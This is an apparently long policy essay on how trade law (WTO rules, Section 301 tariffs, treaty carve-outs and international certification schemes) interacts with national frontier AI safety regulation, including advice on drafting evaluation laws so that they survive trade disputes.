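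The phrase "equivalent restrictive effect" leaves Malaysia some choice of method, so it might not have to copy the American ban word for word. But a milder rule, such as a warning label, would hardly qualify. The clause therefore sets how much Malaysia must restrict trade, whereas WTO law lets each government choose how much risk to accept.

China could complain to the WTO about a Malaysian ban. Malaysia's agreement with the United States would not excuse a breach, because China is not a party to that agreement. Malaysia would have to prove that an exception applied. Because both countries take part in the MPIA, China could obtain a final ruling. Malaysia might then have to choose between Chinese retaliation and American tariffs.

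A separate article commits Malaysia to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. Even so, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia.

The agreement also lets the United States withdraw and restore its April 2025 tariff if Malaysia makes a trade deal with a country that threatens essential American interests and talks fail. The Supreme Court has since removed the legal basis for the April 2025 rates, but the November proposals include an alternative rate of 25% for Malaysia that could serve as a replacement.

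Digital terms could affect a partner's own safety rules more directly. ITIF (2026) reports that South Korea promised, in a separate trade and investment deal, not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services policy. If South Korea passed the example law and only American models exceeded the threshold, the United States could say the law broke that promise. South Korea would reply that the threshold is neutral and the danger is real. In a WTO dispute, a panel would examine that reply, but here USTR could decide for itself whether to accept it.

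### How a target can respond

A country facing Section 301 tariffs can challenge them at the WTO, and it may not have to defend its AI law there. The main precedent is China's complaint about the tariffs that the United States imposed from 2018, after USTR found that China pressured American companies to hand over technology. In September 2020, a WTO panel found that the tariffs broke the most-favoured-nation rule and exceeded the maximum rates the United States had promised. China did not need to disprove USTR's finding to show this.

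The United States defended the tariffs as protection for public morals, arguing that theft and coercion offend American ideas of right and wrong. The panel accepted that such ideas could count as public morals but found that the United States had not explained how taxing the chosen products would protect those morals. The United States appealed to the vacant Appellate Body in October 2020. The tariffs are still in force, now at rates from 7.5% to 100%.

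Brazil is trying the same route. It held consultations with the United States on 25 September 2026 and requested a panel on 24 November, according to the WTO. It is challenging both the 25% tariff and the 12.5% forced-labour tariff, which total 37.5% when both apply to the same product. The United States blocked this first panel request.

Brazil alleges breaches of GATT and of the WTO's rules on dispute settlement, probably including the ban on unilateral findings at issue in the 2000 ruling on Section 301. The United States could answer that it found Brazil's conduct unreasonable, not unlawful. That might defeat the procedural claim, but it would not excuse a tariff above the promised rate. Even if Brazil won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

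The EU could also use its anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023. The law applies when another country restricts or threatens to restrict trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decides by qualified majority whether there is coercion. If talks then fail, the EU can respond with tariffs or with limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property rights. There is no public record of the EU using these powers.

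An American demand to weaken the AI Act in exchange for lower tariffs would be good evidence of coercion, and the EU would not have to prove that the Act's premise was correct. The steel tariffs are a less clear case because the United States imposed them for other stated reasons and now refuses to lower them. The EU would have to show that the United States is keeping them in place to change European policy.

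So far the EU has preferred to negotiate. It responded to the July announcement by seeking talks, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has stressed shared goals such as fair competition online. By the end of April 2026 this had not brought relief on steel, according to Euronews (2026). The EU has some bargaining power. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* reports that the EU's side of the Turnberry deal expires in December 2029 and the EU can suspend it if the United States does not carry out its terms by the end of 2026.

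### Bargaining between the United States and China

China can hurt the United States economically, for instance by withholding rare earths, and the two governments have set up a US–China Board of Trade to exchange concessions. After Trump visited China in May 2026, USTR asked for comments on the board, which is meant to identify "non-sensitive" products for lower tariffs. The November proposals would exempt goods on the board's lists, including fireworks, tableware and Christmas lights.

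At their summit in Washington on 24 September, the US and Chinese presidents extended their trade truce and created a channel for reporting AI incidents, but chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to the Business Times column *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* The United States has already suspended one export-control rule in return for rare earths, so the column goes too far in arguing that governments can trade away tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability. China can evidently bargain over parts of the controls without persuading the United States that their premise is wrong.

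### The case for and against these tools

Supporters argue that trade treaties do not cover every unfair rule and that the WTO is too slow for technology companies. A Section 301 case can end within a year, sooner than many WTO panels report. ITIF says the aim is to make other governments regulate even-handedly, not to stop them from regulating. The points about speed and gaps in the treaties are fair, but the complaint about the WTO is less persuasive from the United States, which has kept the Appellate Body empty.

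Critics object that USTR is both the accuser and the judge. The 2026 cases support this objection, since officials presented the investigations as replacements for tariffs before USTR had finished examining the evidence. Appleton adds that the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade tie smaller countries to American policy without a vote in Congress. The United States also applies a double standard to judgments about risk. It says no panel may review its own view of the danger from Chinese access to chips, yet Section 301 lets USTR decide whether another country's view of AI risk is reasonable.

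The most serious objection for AI safety is that a tariff threat can succeed against a sound law as easily as against a protectionist one, since its success depends mainly on how much the target sells to the United States. A formal Section 301 case is still better for the target than the private warnings over steel, because USTR must publish its reasons and defend them in court if an importer sues.

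## Writing safety rules and agreements that limit later disputes

A legislature can prevent many trade complaints by drafting its safety law carefully. Treaty negotiators can go further and stop other governments from contesting the law's premise. They usually still let those governments challenge how the law is applied, because otherwise a government could call any trade barrier a safety measure. Existing treaties do this in different ways for labour law, banking rules, tobacco and the environment. No trade agreement is publicly known to do it for frontier AI, so the comparisons with AI below are inferences.

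### Five choices for the drafter

The drafter should first name the harm the law is meant to prevent and attach the evidence for it, because explanations officials offer after a dispute begins carry little weight. A stated purpose of "protecting life from models that help people make biological weapons" fits the general exceptions, while "safe and sovereign AI" would be easy for a complainant to challenge.

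The law should then define the models it covers by their abilities or training computation, never by the developer's home country. Abilities are more closely tied to the danger, but computation is easy to check, and legislatures have less experience with rules about abilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that capability-based bans have no precedent in domestic AI law and occur in only a handful of the countries compared.

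A drafter can use both measures. In the earlier example, the evaluator tested ten models above the threshold, while eight dangerous models among the twenty just below it went on sale untested. If a three-day screening test flags seven of those eight, along with three harmless ones, the evaluator runs the full test on twenty models, and only one dangerous model goes on sale without it. At 90 days each, the full tests take 1,800 days, so the evaluator needs five teams working all year instead of three.

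Accepting equivalent foreign tests would reduce that burden. If foreign results replace 60 days of work for each of ten of the twenty models, the total falls to 1,200 days and four teams are enough. The law should state what a foreign test must cover and require written reasons for any refusal.

Regulators can already judge whether a foreign laboratory is competent, because national accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through two international networks, ILAC and IAF. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership as a sign that a country can cooperate across borders. But a competent laboratory may still test for different dangers, so countries also need deliberate overlap between their rules, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls regulatory interoperability. The European Parliament has proposed a starting point,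 a "global minimum floor" of protections against the most serious risks. Evaluators could share tests for those risks and add their own for local ones.

The government should notify the whole bill to the WTO while legislators can still change it. It can do so under both the TBT Agreement and GATS without conceding which one applies. The TBT Committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. If legislators later add an important chapter, as EU legislators did with the rules on general-purpose models, the government should notify the bill again.

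Officials should also record the alternatives they rejected and why. If a complainant later proposed a 30-day test, the government could point to a note that one dangerous ability appeared only on day 80, as in the earlier example. Such records can also hurt the government. A memo concluding that 30 days would be enough would be the complainant's best evidence, but if officials had reached that conclusion, the government should have chosen 30 days.

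### The example law redrafted

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Not stated | To protect life from models that substantially help people make biological weapons or disable essential services; evidence in an annex |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, plus any smaller model that a published screening test flags; no exemption by nationality or ownership |
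| Effect of the test | Developer may sell the model whatever the result | Developer may sell the model only if it passes; it may fix a failed model and apply again |
| Time | 90 days | As soon as the tests are complete, and within 90 days; applications in order of arrival |
| Foreign tests | Not mentioned | Accepted from any country if they cover the published list and the same version of the model |
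| Access | Not mentioned | The least access each test needs |
| Review | None | Yearly review of the threshold, pass mark and time limit |

The most important change is to add a pass mark for evaluations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* treats the consequence of an evaluation as one of the four main ways countries' rules differ. A legislature can add the pass mark later. The Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, adopted prohibitions in 2023 and a certification framework for them in 2026.

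The pass mark in the redraft makes the TBT Agreement more likely to apply, and the complainant can now dispute whether the screening test works. The complainant can also still allege discrimination if every model that has to take the full test is foreign, but the government would have a better answer because domestic models take the same screening test. The factual dispute also narrows from whether large models are dangerous to whether a particular model helps a novice make a pathogen, which evaluators can test.

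### Treaty clauses that protect a premise

| Clause | What it excludes | What a tribunal can still review | How a government could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour chapter of CAFTA-DR | Claims under the chapter about the quality of a labour law | Repeated failure to enforce the law, if it affects trade | Keep the law weak |
| Prudential clause in GATS | Claims against measures that protect the financial system | Whether the reason is genuine and the measure serves it | Call a barrier to foreign banks prudential |
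| Tobacco clause in the CPTPP | Claims by foreign investors | Claims by other governments | Single out one foreign company without having to pay compensation |
| Environmental clause in the USMCA | Claims against measures needed to comply with listed treaties | Whether a treaty requires the measure, and whether its main purpose is to restrict trade | Go further than the treaty requires |

CAFTA-DR is a trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Its members can bring a labour dispute only if a government's sustained or recurring failure to enforce its own laws affects trade. In 2011 the United States requested a panel, alleging that Guatemala had not made employers obey court orders to reinstate dismissed workers and had not inspected workplaces properly.

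The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) interpreted the clause fairly generously. A failure affects trade if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer that exports to other members or competes with imports from them. The United States did not have to prove that prices changed or that Guatemala intended the result. Guatemala, which held the evidence about its own decisions, had to justify them as a reasonable use of its discretion or resources.

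The United States still lost. It proved only one inspection failure, in 2007, when a clothing manufacturer obstructed inspectors and the labour ministry did not follow up. The panel also found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders, but not through a course of inaction that affected trade. Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR faults panel* reports that USTR said the panel had "incorrectly concluded" this last point. ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* argues that a complainant cannot get the evidence it needs without the power to subpoena companies. The panel did not formally require employers' records, but the criticism fairly describes the practical difficulty. The panel also gave little weight to anonymous workers' statements, three of which had almost identical paragraphs. A future panel might likewise give little weight to anonymous statements from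 whistleblowers at AI companies.

A similar clause for AI would let governments complain only that another member was failing to enforce its own safety law. If a regulator repeatedly let a domestic developer skip the 90-day test, the advantage would be easy to show, since on the earlier figures it would be $180 million in sales per release. But the clause would offer little help to a foreign developer that considers the law too strict. To protect the law's premise fully, the members would also have to rule out claims under the agreement's other chapters and at the WTO.

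**Banking.** GATS lets governments take measures "for prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors, even if those measures break its other rules. Governments may not use them to avoid their commitments. In *Argentina – Financial Services*, Panama challenged Argentine rules that disadvantaged companies from countries that did not cooperate on tax information. Argentina invoked the prudential clause to defend two of these rules, on reinsurance and access to its capital market.

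In 2015 the panel accepted that governments can choose their own prudential aims and act before a danger is imminent, but it found no rational link between Argentina's aims and the two rules. In 2016 the Appellate Body confirmed that the clause can cover any kind of measure affecting financial services. Argentina still won, because the Appellate Body reversed the finding that the services being compared were alike.

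This is probably the best model for AI, because the government has to show a rational link but doesn't have to prove that milder measures would fail. Without a pass mark, the example law might fail even the rational-link test.

Many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation from a government before arbitrators. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought such claims against Australia and Uruguay and lost both. The CPTPP lets a government block these claims against its tobacco controls, even after a company has filed one, but other governments can still challenge the controls. A similar clause for AI would stop a developer's local subsidiary from claiming compensation for the 90-day wait, but Japan, for example, could still challenge the law's premise. Negotiators would also have to define an AI safety measure, which is harder than defining a tobacco control.

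The USMCA protects measures that its members need to comply with seven environmental agreements, provided that their main purpose is not to impose a disguised trade restriction. NAFTA's version was stricter because a member with several equally effective ways to comply had to choose the one that conflicted least with the trade agreement. Under either clause, the environmental treaty defines what counts as dangerous, and a trade panel examines only how a government carries out the treaty. Negotiators could add an AI treaty to the list, but that treaty would have to contain specific duties, such as testing before sale.

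### AI agreements that restrict trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-depleting chemicals and bans its members from trading them with countries that have not joined. Members had to stop importing the original controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. But the protocol allows trade with a non-member if the members find that the country complies with the same limits. Every UN member has since joined. No government brought a GATT or WTO case against the bans, so no panel has decided whether they were lawful.

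*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each had adopted international standards and could enforce them. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also ban chip exports to those countries. Enforcing these bans could be a condition of certification, so that no country could benefit from the system while leaving enforcement to others.

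Trager and colleagues argue that the bans appear compatible with trade law, based on the general and security exceptions and the international standards that the new organisation would set. They expect the bans to pass the necessity test if the bans reduce the risks, but concede that this depends on how the bans are designed.

An uncertified country would have a good case against the import ban. In 1952 a GATT panel ruled against a Belgian levy that exempted goods from countries with a suitable system of family allowances, because the levy discriminated between countries according to their social policies. Certification would also make market access depend on a country's policies. The certified countries would then need an exception, and their main obstacle would be the ban on arbitrary discrimination. If they rejected a model that passed every test because its developer was in an uncertified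 country, they would repeat the American mistake in the 1998 shrimp case, where the United States judged boats by their home country rather than individually.

The organisation could avoid much of this problem by copying the Montreal Protocol's exception for non-members that comply with its rules. It could also test individual models from uncertified countries. The ban on products made with uncertified AI would still be hard to defend, because a shirt designed with an uncertified model is no more dangerous than any other shirt. The ban would work only by putting pressure on the country where the model was developed.

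*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to countries outside it. The paper compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but GATT's security exception lists nuclear materials and not chips. To justify this denial under trade law, members would therefore need the same arguments the United States needs for its own chip controls.

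The Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China agree to limit the use of AI to automate AI research and that the United States give it access to chips on equal terms in return. The institute argues that China would not accept such limits while the United States kept restricting its chips, because accepting them would mean giving up its best chance of catching up through better algorithms. The United States would keep the controls until the two governments reached a deal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that smuggling and more efficient algorithms weaken the controls as a bargaining tool.

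This exchange would remove most of China's reason to complain, but it could help other countries' cases. If the United States supplied China freely and still required licences for Brazil or Malaysia, those countries could claim equal treatment under Article I of GATT. The United States might reply that those countries had not agreed to slow down, but this would be a weak answer to a country that has no frontier developers to slow down. The deal would be much safer from such claims if any WTO member could get chips by accepting terms suited to its own industry. If the deal collapsed and the United States restored the controls, China could revive its complaint.

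### What a Security Council resolution would change

A binding UN Security Council resolution would help defend any of these agreements in a trade dispute. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the Council can impose trade restrictions that every member state must carry out. The security exceptions in GATT and GATS cover such duties under the UN Charter. The Charter also gives these duties priority over other treaties, which would help in disputes under the TBT Agreement.

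No panel has applied the Charter exception. A panel would probably ask whether the Security Council resolution required the restriction, without questioning the Council's judgement of the danger, so that judgement would be almost impossible to challenge. A resolution that only encouraged countries to restrict trade would not be enough, because the exception covers only obligations.

The UN Security Council has imposed export rules on all states before, when it required them in 2004 to control exports of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But China and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the Council is unlikely to bind either of them to an agreement it hasn't signed. A resolution based on an agreement both had signed would have a better chance of passing, though Britain, France or Russia could still veto it.

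WTO members can also waive their own rules. In 2003 they did so for governments that ban rough diamonds from countries outside the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to stop rebel groups from financing wars. A waiver formally needs approval from three-quarters of the members, but they normally decide by consensus, so an excluded country could object.

### Whether these clauses shelter protectionism

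Critics fear that governments would use such clauses to protect their own industries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese contributors, says that some countries pursue strategic advantage "under the guise of" technology control. The same suspicion applies to China's proposed controls on AI exports. If no panel could review a government's claim of danger, the government could keep out a foreign model by declaring it unsafe.

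A clause can protect a safety measure's premise from challenge and leave the rest of the measure open to review. It might bar panels from questioning whether a listed ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, endangers life. Panels could still ask whether the measure has a rational link to that danger and whether officials treat similar models alike, a test that an exemption for a domestic laboratory would fail.

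Another reply is to let specialists judge the premise. Under the CPTPP's financial chapter, if a foreign investor sues and the government defends its measure on prudential grounds, the two countries' financial authorities first try to agree whether the defence is valid. If they agree, their decision binds the arbitrators. AI evaluators from the two countries could do the same, though they would need to share test results that their governments may prefer to keep secret.

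A broad clause is hard to justify, because panels already accept respected minority opinions about danger. A narrow one would mainly spare a government from having to defend a well-supported premise and from the risk that a panel wrongly rejects it. Requiring all members to agree before adding an ability to the list would stop one government from declaring translation software a threat to life, but it would also delay protection against a danger that evaluators had just discovered.
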